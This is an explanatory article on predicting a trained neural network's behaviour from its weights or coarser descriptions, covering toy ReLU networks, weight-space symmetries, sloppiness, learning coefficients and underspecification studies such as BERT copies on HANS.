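# Predicting a neural network's behaviour from its weights or from higher-level descriptions

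## What it means to predict a trained network

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long chain of multiplications and additions. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) describes a basic design that has not changed since the field began. Units that imitate nerve cells pass signals along links, and each link has a number called its weight. The largest networks have trillions of weights. Each unit multiplies every incoming signal by the weight of its link and adds up the results. During training, a learning algorithm adjusts the weights until the network gives suitable outputs.

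A network is defined by its architecture and its weights. The architecture is the number of units, their arrangement in layers, and the rule each unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. Engineers choose the architecture, and training determines the weights. A weight setting is one complete list of values for the weights.

People want to know what a neural network will do once it is trained. A company may need to know whether its chatbot will ever explain how to make a poison gas, and a passenger may need to know whether a self-driving car will cope with fog. They could make these predictions from the network's weights, but they usually use a coarser description, such as test scores, a list of concepts that researchers have found inside the network, a short program that imitates it, or a sketch of the chatbot's character. The best description to use depends heavily on the behaviour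 they want to predict.

### A network small enough to work by hand

Network A has two inputs, x1 and x2, two units in a middle or "hidden" layer, and one output:

- first hidden unit: h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- second hidden unit: h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- output: y = h1 + h2

Each unit applies an activation function to the weighted sum of its inputs. ReLU (rectified linear unit) is an activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Network A has six weights. The first hidden unit multiplies x1 by 1 and x2 by −1, the second multiplies them by −1 and 1, and the output unit multiplies both hidden values by 1. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) write much larger networks in the same form. A network with one hidden layer is M(x) = W2 φ(W1 x), where W1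 and W2 are tables of weights and φ is the activation function.

For the input (5, 2), the two sums are 3 and −3. ReLU keeps the 3 and replaces the −3 with 0, so the output is 3 + 0 = 3. A run from input to output is called a forward pass, and the values the units take during it, here 3 and 0, are called activations. The input (2, 5) gives the activations 0 and 3 and the same output. Activations change with the input while the weights stay the same, which is why *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* treats weights as the most natural context-independent parts of a network.

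A network's function is the pairing of every possible input with its output. Network A's function is |x1 − x2|, so "It returns the distance between its inputs" describes the same network at a higher level. This description gives every output correctly without referring to units or weights. It also fits other weight settings, such as the one produced by exchanging the two hidden units, which leaves every output unchanged.

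A network's behaviour is narrower than its function. It is what the network outputs on the inputs it actually receives, under a stated prompt, sampling rule and surrounding software. Suppose the software around Network A always puts the larger number first. The description "it subtracts the second input from the first" then predicts the behaviour perfectly, but it is wrong about the function, as the input (2, 5) would show.

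### The trivial answer

For one known input, nothing predicts a network's output better than its weights, because anyone who has them and the architecture can run the forward pass and read off the output. *On the Limits of Hierarchically Embedded Logic in Classical Neural Networks* (2025) states that "once you know the wiring and weights, the net can't do anything else".

A network's wiring alone is not enough to predict its behaviour. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) recall that a full map of the neurons and connections of *C. elegans*, a tiny worm, was not enough to explain how its nervous system produces its behaviour. Such a map shows only which weights are not zero, as Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) point out in *Visualizing Weights*. Researchers who study artificial networks can also read the weights' actual values. *A concentration result for multilayer feedforward neural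 networks* (Koponen, 2026) similarly separates full from partial information. The weights and activation function are among the things that determine the output exactly, but the paper works with only the number of layers, rough bounds on their size, and the approximate distribution of the weights.

Chance is the one exception to the trivial answer. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each forward pass gives a probability for every possible next token, and the surrounding software usually draws one at random. The weights determine the probabilities but not which token is drawn. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which sets out a general framework for such forecasts, uses a biased coin to illustrate the error that remains. If heads comes up with probability 0.7 and the forecast is exactly 0.7, the average squared error is still 0.7 × 0.3²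 + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If the software always picks the most probable token, this error disappears and the trivial answer holds in full.

### Where running the network is not enough

Developers often cannot run a model on the inputs it will receive, because those inputs do not exist yet. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that developers typically test a language model on hundreds to thousands of queries, while a deployed model processes billions a day. This difference in scale matters even if the test queries are typical. If query i has probability p_i of drawing out a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer among n queries is 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n). When the risk is one in a million per query, that chance is 0.1% for a thousand test queries and 63% for a million user queries.

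In other cases the target is an average, which a single forward pass does not give. Suppose that both inputs of Network A are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Running the network on ten thousand random pairs would typically estimate the average output to within about 0.01. The average can also be calculated without any runs, because the difference x1 − x2 follows a bell curve with variance 2, and the average absolute value of such a number is 2/√π, or about 1.128. Wu and colleagues compare these two methods to estimating an integral from random points and solving it with a formula. They look for approximate formulas that start from the weights of a particular network.

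Sampling is even less practical for rare events. The bell curve gives a probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, or once in 65 million runs, that the output of Network A exceeds 8 on the same inputs. Somebody who ran the network a million times would almost certainly see no such output and might report a probability of zero. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, posed this problem for small language models, with a formally specified distribution of inputs and a property of the output too rare for random sampling to find. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, work with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Their models always output the most probable token, so each input determines the output, and the difficulty comes entirely from the number of possible inputs.

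A network that acts over many steps is also hard to predict because its outputs affect its next inputs. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a self-driving car about to leave for the mountains in rain and fog, whose passengers want to know whether it will arrive safely. The weights of the car's controller contain no information about that afternoon's traffic, so a predictor would also need a model of the road, the weather and the other drivers. Errors in that model could outweigh the benefit of knowing the weights exactly.

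Finally, running the network may cost too much or be impossible. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) observes that the weights of many leading systems are not available outside the companies that made them, so outsiders can study only the systems' behaviour. Some filters have to judge a prompt before the model answers it. A company may also want to predict how accurate its next model will be before paying to train it, when the weights do not yet exist.

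### Predictor, target and budget

Any forecast of a network has a predictor, a target and a budget. The predictor is the person, formula or model that turns a description of the network into a forecast. The target is the thing forecast, which may be one output, an average over inputs, or a property such as accuracy. The budget is the computation, data and access that the predictor may use.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* builds the budget into its definition of predictability. Take all predictors of a certain kind that stay within a budget b, and call this family F_b. A system's unpredictability is the lowest average penalty that any member of the family can reach:

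Q = min over p̂ in F_b of E[S(p̂, v)]

Here p̂ is the forecast, v is the outcome, and S is a penalty that is lowest on average for honest probabilities, such as the squared error in the coin example. If F_b contains every computable function and nothing in the system is random, Q is zero, which is the trivial answer again. Calling a network "predictable" therefore means little without a stated budget.

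The same paper uses six imaginary self-driving cars to show how the choice of target matters. All six have an average performance of 62.5%, so one number predicts the average for every car, but the cars differ in what predicts their performance on a single trip. A simple curve based on how winding the road is predicts the first car well, and one based on fog predicts the second. The third and fourth need both variables, and simple formulas seem to predict the last two poorly even with both.

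The goal in that framework is to predict whether an output will be good (for example, correct or safe), which can be much easier than predicting the output itself. Most people would expect a pocket calculator to multiply two eight-digit numbers correctly, even if they had no idea what the product was.

The most useful description of Network A depends on what is being predicted. For the output on (5, 2), the weights and the distance sentence work equally well. For the average output, or the chance of an output above 8, the distance sentence is the better starting point because it reduces the problem to a known fact about bell curves. If only ten pairs of inputs ever occur, a list of ten past results is enough, even without understanding the network. If an engineer doubles the weight between the second hidden unit and the output, the output on (5, 2) is still 3, but the output on (2, 5) rises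 to 6. This change can be calculated from the six weights but not from the distance sentence.

The predictor matters too. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) tests whether Claude, a language model, can name the game a network plays when given the network's weights in a prompt and no tools for running it. The same weights are a far more useful description for a computer that can run the network. Comparisons can also easily leave out the work of discovering and checking the distance sentence, which somebody had to do before anyone could use it with little effort.

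### Levels of description

A level of description is how much detail about the network a description keeps. Six levels cover most of the research on prediction.

| Level | What the description contains | Network A at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Every weight, with the architecture | (1, −1), (−1, 1), (1, 1) |
| Activations | The values of the units on particular inputs | On (5, 2): 3 and 0 |
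| Concepts | What units, or groups of units, stand for | "How far x1 exceeds x2" and "how far x2 exceeds x1" |
| Program | Steps that lead to the same outputs | Subtract the smaller input from the larger |
| Test results | Outputs or scores on past inputs | (5, 2) → 3; (2, 5) → 3; (4, 4) → 0 |
| Traits | General tendencies | Never negative; the order of the inputs makes no difference |

Concepts and programs describe the network's internals. Test results and traits are behavioural descriptions, based only on its inputs and outputs. A chatbot's traits might include caution or a readiness to agree with the user.

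Deriving a higher-level description from the weights takes work and can go wrong. Voss and colleagues compare weights to a compiled computer program, in which every instruction is visible but the meaning has to be recovered. One of their methods multiplies the weights of neighbouring layers together and ignores the activation function in between. On Network A this gives (x1 − x2) + (x2 − x1) = 0, a network that always outputs zero. They found the same cancellation in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. Some of its units detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture in either direction. In the multiplied weights, certain earlier units appeared to have no influence on these detectors, but those units actually excited the detectors in some contexts and inhibited them in others.

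The idea that one system has several valid descriptions comes largely from the neuroscientist David Marr. In *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, Marr and Poggio (1976) argued for four nearly independent levels for understanding the nervous system. The commonly used version has three, which Marr and colleagues explain with a cash register. At the computational level, it performs addition. At the algorithmic level, it adds decimal digits from the right and carries. At the implementation level, it is a set of gears or a silicon chip. For Network A, the three descriptions would be the distance it computes, the sum of two one-sided differences it uses to compute that distance, and the six weights with their units.

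Weights and activations belong roughly to Marr's implementation level, and concepts and programs to his algorithmic level. Ku and colleagues warn that neural networks blur the line between these two levels, and Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, calls any attempt at a complete list of levels arbitrary. Test results and traits have no obvious place in the scheme because it has no level for behaviour. According to Poggio, an earlier version that he wrote with Werner Reichardt had behaviour as its top level, but Marr insisted on replacing it with computation, meaning the problem that a system solves and the reasons for solving it that way.

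The computational level can also yield forecasts. Language models are trained to predict the next token. McCoy and colleagues, whose work Ku and colleagues summarise, reasoned from this objective alone that such models should do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where frequency ought not to matter. When they tested this, GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, counted the letters in a list with 97% accuracy when the answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29, probably because people write the number 30 more often. The forecast required no access to GPT-4's weights, but it gave only the direction of the effect, and the researchers had to run the model to learn its size.

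## Why many weight settings give the same function

A network's weights and architecture determine its function, but many different weight settings can give the same function. Even Network A, with only six weights, has infinitely many settings that produce the same output. A list of weights therefore includes details that don't affect the function. It also leaves out the factors outside the network that affect the behaviour users see.

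### One weight setting, several behaviours

Suppose a programmer fixes the second input of Network A at 0 and lets users choose the first input from 0 to 10. The output rises as the first input increases. If the programmer fixes the second input at 10 instead, the output falls as the first input increases, even though the weights are the same. Prompts likewise change how a language model responds to the rest of its input. A company that places "Answer only in French" before every question fixes part of the input and gets French answers, while another company gets English answers from the same weights.

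Random sampling can produce different texts from the same prompt, and rounding can do so even without sampling. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the sum. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds back to 10¹⁶, so (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0 while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors split long sums into parts, and the split can depend on the hardware and on how many requests the processor handles at once. The differences are usually tiny, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which token is more probable, and every later token is then chosen to follow a different text.

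The surrounding software also affects the output. A filter can replace an answer with a refusal, and a search tool can add today's news to the input. Someone predicting from the weights alone would miss both effects.

### Exact symmetries

A symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the function unchanged. In *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) write this as f(ρ(θ); x) = f(θ; x) for every input x, where θ is the weight setting and ρ is the change. They describe reordering hidden units as perhaps the most studied case. If two units in a layer swap places and keep their incoming and outgoing weights, the next layer adds the same numbers in a different order.

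ReLU networks also allow rescaling. For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z). An engineer can therefore multiply all the weights into a hidden unit by c and divide the weights out of it by c, and the two changes cancel. Both symmetries apply to Network A:

| Change | Weights into the first unit, into the second, and out | Hidden values on (5, 2) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, −1), (−1, 1), (1, 1) | 3 and 0 | 3 |
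| Exchange the units | (−1, 1), (1, −1), (1, 1) | 0 and 3 | 3 |
| Rescale the first unit by 10 | (10, −10), (−1, 1), (0.1, 1) | 30 and 0 | 3 |

No other changes preserve Network A's function. The graph of |x1 − x2| has a single crease, along the line x1 = x2. Every hidden unit that affects the output creates a crease where its weighted sum is zero, so both units' creases must lie on that line. The units must also be active on opposite sides of it, or the output would be zero on one side. Only the order of the units and one scale for each can still vary. The weights can move in six independent directions, two of which preserve the function and four of which change it.

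The same edit can have different effects on weight settings that give the same function. Adding 0.1 to the first outgoing weight of the original Network A raises the output on (5, 2) from 3 to 3.3. The same edit to the rescaled version raises it from 3 to 30 × 0.2 = 6. Rounding the weights or training them further can also affect the two versions differently.

The units in a layer of 32 can be ordered in 32! = 32 × 31 × … × 1 ways, or about 2.6 × 10³⁵, and a network with two such layers has about 7 × 10⁷⁰ orderings. With so many orderings, comparing two weight lists directly is nearly useless, which is why many programs that take weights as input ignore the order of the units. However, specifying one of the 32! orderings takes only about 118 bits. If each of the 32 units has 32 incoming weights of 16 bits, those weights take up 16,384 bits, so a description that drops only the order saves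 less than 1%.

Networks with the activation function tanh, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, have a different symmetry. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a unit leaves the function unchanged. With 32 units, the 2³² choices of sign and the 32! orderings of the units give about 1.1 × 10⁴⁵ equivalent settings. ReLU units lack this symmetry because ReLU(−3) is 0, while −ReLU(3) is −3.

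Language models have further symmetries of their own. Their last step turns a list of scores, one per token, into probabilities, and Han and colleagues note that adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. A much larger family comes from attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine how much information each token takes from others. A head multiplies the vector x_i of one token by a query matrix W_Q and the vector x_j of another by a key matrix W_K. The score for the pair is

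s = x_i W_Q W_Kᵀ x_jᵀ

The weights affect this score only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. Replacing W_Q with W_Q M and W_Kᵀ with M⁻¹ W_Kᵀ, for any invertible matrix M, leaves that product unchanged because M and its inverse cancel. If queries and keys have 64 components, M has 64² = 4,096 free entries, so each head's weights can move in 4,096 independent directions without any effect. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads would have about 590,000 such directions.

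Positional encodings, which mark each token's position in the text, can remove most of this freedom. If the model adds the encoding to the token's vector before the head, M still cancels. Many recent models instead use rotary encodings, which rotate each pair of query and key components by an angle that depends on the position. A rotation R, set by the distance between the two tokens, then comes between the two matrices, and the score stays the same only if M R M⁻¹ = R for every distance. When each pair of components rotates at its own speed, M can only rotate and scale each pair separately. That leaves two free numbers per pair, or 64 per head instead of 4,096.

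### When there are no other symmetries

Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that if two tanh networks with one hidden layer compute the same function and neither has redundant units, they have the same number of hidden units and differ only by reordering and sign flips of those units. Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026) explain in *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* that a network has no redundant units if every hidden unit has at least one nonzero incoming weight and one nonzero outgoing weight, and no two units have the same incoming weights and bias, even after a sign flip. A bias is a constant that a unit adds to its weighted sum.

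A random choice of weights meets the condition with probability one. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, studied the exceptions because trained weights are not random and training may favour solutions that need fewer units. Suppose two units have identical incoming weights, and outgoing weights of 3 and 2. Any two outgoing weights that add up to 5 give the same function, including 105 and −100. If they are 5 and 0, the second unit has no influence, so its incoming weights can take any value. The equivalent settings therefore form one connected set instead of isolated points. Farrugia-Roberts proved that a path of straight segments links any two of them, and that seven segments are enough if half of the units could compute the same function.

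The same paper gives a procedure for checking whether two such networks compute the same function without running either. The procedure merges or removes redundant units, flips signs until the incoming weights are positive, and sorts the units. Two networks compute the same function exactly when the procedure produces the same list for both.

Similar results hold for networks with more layers. In *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output*, Fefferman and Markel (1993) proved that two tanh networks with the same output are the same network up to the obvious symmetries. Their theorem requires, among other things, that the ratios of certain pairs of weights are not ratios of small whole numbers, and typical networks meet these requirements. In *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019) took this line of work as evidence that the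 function determines even the architecture, under suitable conditions.

For these networks, a complete record of outputs contains everything in the weights except the order and signs of the hidden units. A much coarser description of the function must usually be less accurate or cover fewer inputs.

### Hidden symmetries in ReLU networks

ReLU networks with several hidden layers can have symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling. For example, Network A could have a second hidden layer with the unit g = ReLU(h2 + w × h1), where w is −1. When x1 is larger than x2, h2 is 0 and w × h1 is negative, so g is 0. When x2 is larger, h1 is 0, so w has no effect. Changing w from −1 to −7 therefore doesn't change g for any input.

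Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, list this as one of four mechanisms. A second is that a unit may be inactive for every input, so that small changes to its weights have no effect. A third is that a later layer may zero out the differences that earlier weights produced. The fourth is that the values reaching a layer may all lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, which leaves the next unit's weights partly undetermined. They also proved that when no hidden layer is narrower than the input, a non-negligible share of weight settings has no hidden symmetries.

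To find out how common hidden symmetries are, they measured functional dimension, the number of independent ways small changes to the weights can change the function. For each architecture, they drew 5,000 random weight settings and computed how the output responded to changes in each weight at many random inputs. Depth here means the number of layers of weights. The input had as many components as each hidden layer had units.

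| Units per hidden layer | Networks at full functional dimension, depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 48% | 3% |
| 15 | 66% | 5% |

Grigsby and colleagues take full dimension as a sign that a network has no hidden symmetries. By that measure, most of the deeper networks have hidden symmetries. All the networks were small and untrained, so the percentages do not apply to a trained language model. The benefit of width also disappeared when the input stayed at five components and only the hidden layers were widened.

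Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, worked out every symmetry for typical networks with two hidden layers whose first hidden layer is no wider than the input. One of these symmetries flips the direction of a ReLU unit, using the identity ReLU(h − 1) = (h − 1) + ReLU(1 − h). Outputs of an earlier ReLU layer are never negative, so a unit with only positive weights passes on their weighted sum unchanged. Such a unit can supply the extra h, and the output bias can supply the −1.

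Their results also give a lower bound on the share of weight settings that have no symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling. With n1 units in the first hidden layer and n2 in the second, the share is at least 1 − n2 × 2^(−n1) − n1 × 2^(−n1 × n2), which is about 84% for five units in each layer and 99% for ten. Grigsby and colleagues found a share of 48% for ten units and one more hidden layer. This suggests that hidden symmetries become more common with depth, although the two papers draw their random weights differently. Checking each pair of neighbouring layers separately would not reveal all of these symmetries. Gegenfurtner and colleagues constructed networks that have hidden symmetries even though no pair of neighbouring layers does.

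### Directions that change almost nothing

Many more weight changes do affect the function, but too little to matter. The physicists Mark Transtrum, Benjamin Machta and James Sethna developed a geometric account of models with this property. A direction in parameter space is stiff if a small move along it changes the predictions a lot, and sloppy if even a large move changes them very little. In *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025), Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, including Transtrum and Sethna, trace the idea to systems biology, where researchers modelled the interactions of genes and proteins with large sets of equations that contained many unknown reaction rates. These rates could vary by many orders of magnitude without much effect on the fit to experiments or on predictions of new ones.

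The Fisher information matrix measures how strongly a model's predictions respond to small changes in its parameters, and its eigenvalues give the strength of the response along independent directions. In a sloppy model, each eigenvalue is smaller than the one before by a roughly constant factor. If that factor is 10, a move in the tenth direction must be about 30,000 times as long as a move in the first to change the predictions equally, because the response grows with the square of the distance moved. Typical deep networks show a similar pattern. The overwhelming majority of their eigenvalues are tiny, and symmetries make many of them exactly zero.

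Someone forecasting ordinary outputs can therefore ignore most directions in weight space. But the matrix is an average over a particular dataset, so which directions are sloppy depends on the inputs in it. A weight with little effect on the output for everyday photographs may have a large effect for an unusual one.

### The learning coefficient

Eigenvalues describe only the immediate neighbourhood of a weight setting. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures instead how much room there is for nearly optimal weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains the measure as a volume. Training reduces the loss, a number for how wrong the network's outputs are. Take a weight setting where the loss is lowest, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε becomes small,

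V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m − 1)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and m is its multiplicity. A low λ means that the volume shrinks slowly as the demand for accuracy rises, so the network has many nearly equivalent settings. If every one of d weights has its own effect on the loss, λ is d/2, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes. Degeneracy makes it smaller.

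A model with two weights and no activation function shows the difference. Let y = abx, let the correct answer be y = x, and let the average of x² be 1. The average squared error is (ab − 1)², which is zero along the whole curve ab = 1. For an error of at most ε, b must lie within √ε/a of 1/a. If a runs from 1 to 2, the settings within this limit cover an area of 2√ε × ln 2, which is about 0.14 for ε = 0.01 and 0.014 for ε = 0.0001. Cutting the allowed error 100-fold cuts the area 10-fold, so λ is 1/2.

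Suppose instead that the two weights act on separate inputs, y = ax1 + bx2, and the correct answer is y = x1 + x2. If the inputs are independent and the average square of each is 1, the error is (a − 1)² + (b − 1)². The settings with error at most ε fill a disc of area πε, so a 100-fold cut in the allowed error cuts the area 100-fold. Both weights are fully determined, and λ is 1. The model y = abx also has two weights, but only one stiff direction.

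The multiplicity m matters if the correct answer for y = abx is always 0. The error is then (ab)², which is zero whenever a or b is zero, so the perfect settings form a cross. With both weights between 0 and 1, the settings with error below ε have an area of √ε × (1 + ln(1/√ε)). This area falls only about sixfold, from 0.33 to 0.056, for the same cut in ε from 0.01 to 0.0001. Here λ is 1/2 and m is 2. At the centre of the cross, both eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix are zero, which makes both weights seem free, although moving both away from zero increases the error.

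Watanabe's theory also connects this volume to learning. In Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every weight setting given the data, the penalty on a solution with learning coefficient λ is about λ × log n after n data points. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking* finds that the comparison between two solutions with similar training loss depends mainly on the difference between their coefficients, multiplied by log n. If the coefficients differ by 1/2, Bayesian learning favours the more degenerate solution by a factor of about 100 after ten thousand data points. *Patterning* (2026) uses the coefficient to determine which of several algorithms with equal loss Bayesian learning would favour.

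Engineers train real networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it a central open question whether the theory also predicts which solutions gradient descent reaches. Until we know, a low coefficient is good evidence that many nearby settings perform about equally well, but weaker evidence about which function training will produce.

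Researchers have begun to apply the local learning coefficient to language models. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) cites work that used refined versions of the coefficient to track how attention heads take on different roles during training. This use treats degeneracy as a clue to the network's internal structure, but it does not show how well the coefficient would predict what a language model writes.

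### Different networks on the same path

If most directions in weight space hardly matter, networks with very different weights may make similar predictions. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*. They trained networks in 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The configurations differed in architecture, size (0.3 million to 43.9 million weights), training algorithm, treatment of the data and random starting weights. The researchers saved each network at about 70 points during training, for a total of 151,407 models.

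Weight lists of different lengths cannot be compared entry by entry, so the team compared predictions. They described each model by the probabilities it gave the ten classes for each of the 50,000 training pictures. The ten probabilities add up to 1, so each picture contributes nine independent numbers, and each model is a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions. They measured the distance between every pair of models and looked for a few coordinates that would preserve these distances.

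Three coordinates captured 76% of the structure in the distances, and 50 captured 98%. For the 10,000 test pictures, which the networks had not seen in training, they captured 63% and 95%. In a smaller experiment with 792 models on ImageNet, a much larger picture collection, three coordinates captured 84%. Networks that first learned random labels soon joined the same path when they trained on the correct ones. Larger networks followed a similar path to smaller networks of the same type, but moved along it faster.

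The networks shared a path but differed in accuracy. The median test error was 9.6% for the large residual networks (a type of image network) and 39.7% for the plain fully connected ones. Architecture separated the paths more than any other factor, followed by the training algorithm. Networks with the same architecture tended to make the same kinds of mistakes. One could therefore predict much of a network's pattern of errors from its architecture and how far training had progressed, without examining its individual weights.

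A few inputs might be enough to place a network on the path. Mao and colleagues recomputed the coordinates from only 50 of the 50,000 training pictures, or 10 of the 10,000 test pictures, and the new coordinates still preserved much of the structure of the full distances. This measures how well the coordinates reproduce distances between whole sets of predictions, but not how often they would give the right answer for a particular picture.

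The researchers' 2025 paper attributes these narrow training paths mainly to the task. Deep networks are flexible enough to fit even random labels, so a lack of flexibility cannot explain the pattern, and simple linear models, which cannot fit the data perfectly, follow a similar path. In pictures, text and sound, a few directions contain most of the variation, and mathematical analysis of linear models shows that training on such data produces paths with few effective dimensions. The effect is stronger when the starting weights are small compared with the weights of the correct solution, and it weakens with longer training.

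That comparison used text from Wikipedia articles, which suggests that language models meet the same condition, but the paths came from image classifiers. The distances were all measured on ordinary pictures from the two collections, and networks that agree on such pictures can still differ on others.

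## Networks that agree on every test and still differ

Networks with different weights can compute the same function, as Network A and its rescaled version do. Networks can also give the same outputs on every tested input but differ on untested ones, which matters more when predicting a network's behaviour from its test results.

### Network B

Network B takes the same two inputs as Network A but has three hidden units:

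- first hidden unit: h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- second hidden unit: h2 = ReLU(x1)
- third hidden unit: h3 = ReLU(x2)
- output: y = 2h1 − h2 + h3

For the input (5, 2), Network B's hidden values are 3, 5 and 2, so its output is 6 − 5 + 2 = 3, the same as Network A's. The two networks agree whenever both inputs are zero or more. But for (−1, −3), Network B's hidden values are 2, 0 and 0, so it outputs 4, while Network A outputs 2.

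Some algebra on the weights gives the exact difference. Network B's output equals |x1 − x2| + ReLU(−x2) − ReLU(−x1), and the last two terms are zero unless an input is negative. A million tests on non-negative inputs would not reveal these terms, so somebody with only those results could reasonably describe both networks as returning the distance between their inputs. One test on (−1, −3) would correct the mistake, but the results give no reason to try negative numbers rather than, say, very large ones. More tests can help, but no finite set of test inputs can identify every ReLU network.

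Comparing average outputs can miss the difference even when the test inputs include negative numbers. When both inputs come from the bell curve used earlier for Network A, the networks disagree on three quarters of input pairs, but their average outputs are the same because the two extra terms are equally large on average and cancel.

| What two networks share | Example | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
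| Architecture and weights | Two copies of Network A | Only effects from outside, such as rounding or a filter |
| Function | Network A before and after rescaling | The effect of editing the weights or training them further |
| Outputs on the tested inputs | Networks A and B on non-negative inputs | Outputs on all other inputs |
| Average score | Networks A and B on bell-curve inputs | Outputs on the tested inputs as well |

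### Equal scores, different answers elsewhere

Developers mostly compare networks by their average scores. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) measured how much networks with nearly equal scores can differ. They further trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, on a collection of sentence pairs called MNLI. The task was to classify whether the first sentence in each pair implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The training runs differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of a small final layer.

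On 9,815 new pairs from the same collection, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the pairs on average. The team then tested the copies on HANS, a set of pairs that exposes networks relying on shortcuts, such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. A network using that shortcut would conclude that "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with subject and object swapped in this way, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% and averaged 19%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

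The copies performed similarly on some kinds of sentence. Almost all of them did well where the shortcut leads to the right answer, and none scored above 4% on misleading passive sentences. The description "it relies on word overlap" would therefore have predicted every copy's failure on the passives, but for the swapped pairs it would have been accurate for some copies and badly wrong for others.

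D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different networks that do about equally well on new data from the same source as the training data. Details that nobody chose for their effect on behaviour, such as the random seed (the number that fixes the starting weights and other random choices), then determine which network the developer gets.

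The same thing happens in models with only two parameters. In a standard model of an epidemic, each infected person infects others at a rate β and stays infectious for D days on average. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts can be used to estimate only this difference. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is infected at once in the first case and about 5% in the second. Changing β and D while keeping β − 1/D fixed is therefore a sloppy direction for the early data and a stiff one for the later data.

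D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, with different random seeds. The copies' accuracy on ordinary ImageNet test pictures averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. The small differences in accuracy on ordinary pictures did not reliably predict which copies would be most accurate on the pixelated ones.

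Copies also disagreed more on unfamiliar pictures. Two copies gave different answers for 51% of the pictures in ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual settings and positions, compared with 25% of the ImageNet pictures from the same classes. Some of the increase may reflect how hard ObjectNet is, since the copies were right only 26% of the time and two wrong copies can give different wrong answers. A larger network that had first trained on a much bigger picture collection was more accurate on both sets, but its copies still varied far more on some kinds of damaged pictures than on ordinary ones.

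These results limit what we can learn about one network by testing another. If doctors draw ink marks around suspicious spots on the skin, every network trained on their photographs may learn to look for ink. All of them would then fail on photographs without ink, so testing one would be enough to predict the rest. Underspecified networks, however, fail in different ways. D'Amour and colleagues compared two networks that detect diabetic eye disease and differ only in their random seed. The networks' predicted probabilities were about equally reliable for the four types of camera in the training data, but their reliability clearly differed for a fifth type. A hospital with the fifth type of camera would have to test the particular network it planned to use.

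Juneja and colleagues compared the weights of McCoy's copies by looking for paths between them along which the loss stays low. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that grouping the copies by whether such paths connect them gave essentially the same two groups as their results on the misleading word-overlap pairs. The weights could therefore show which copies behaved alike, but learning how a group behaved still required testing at least one copy from it.

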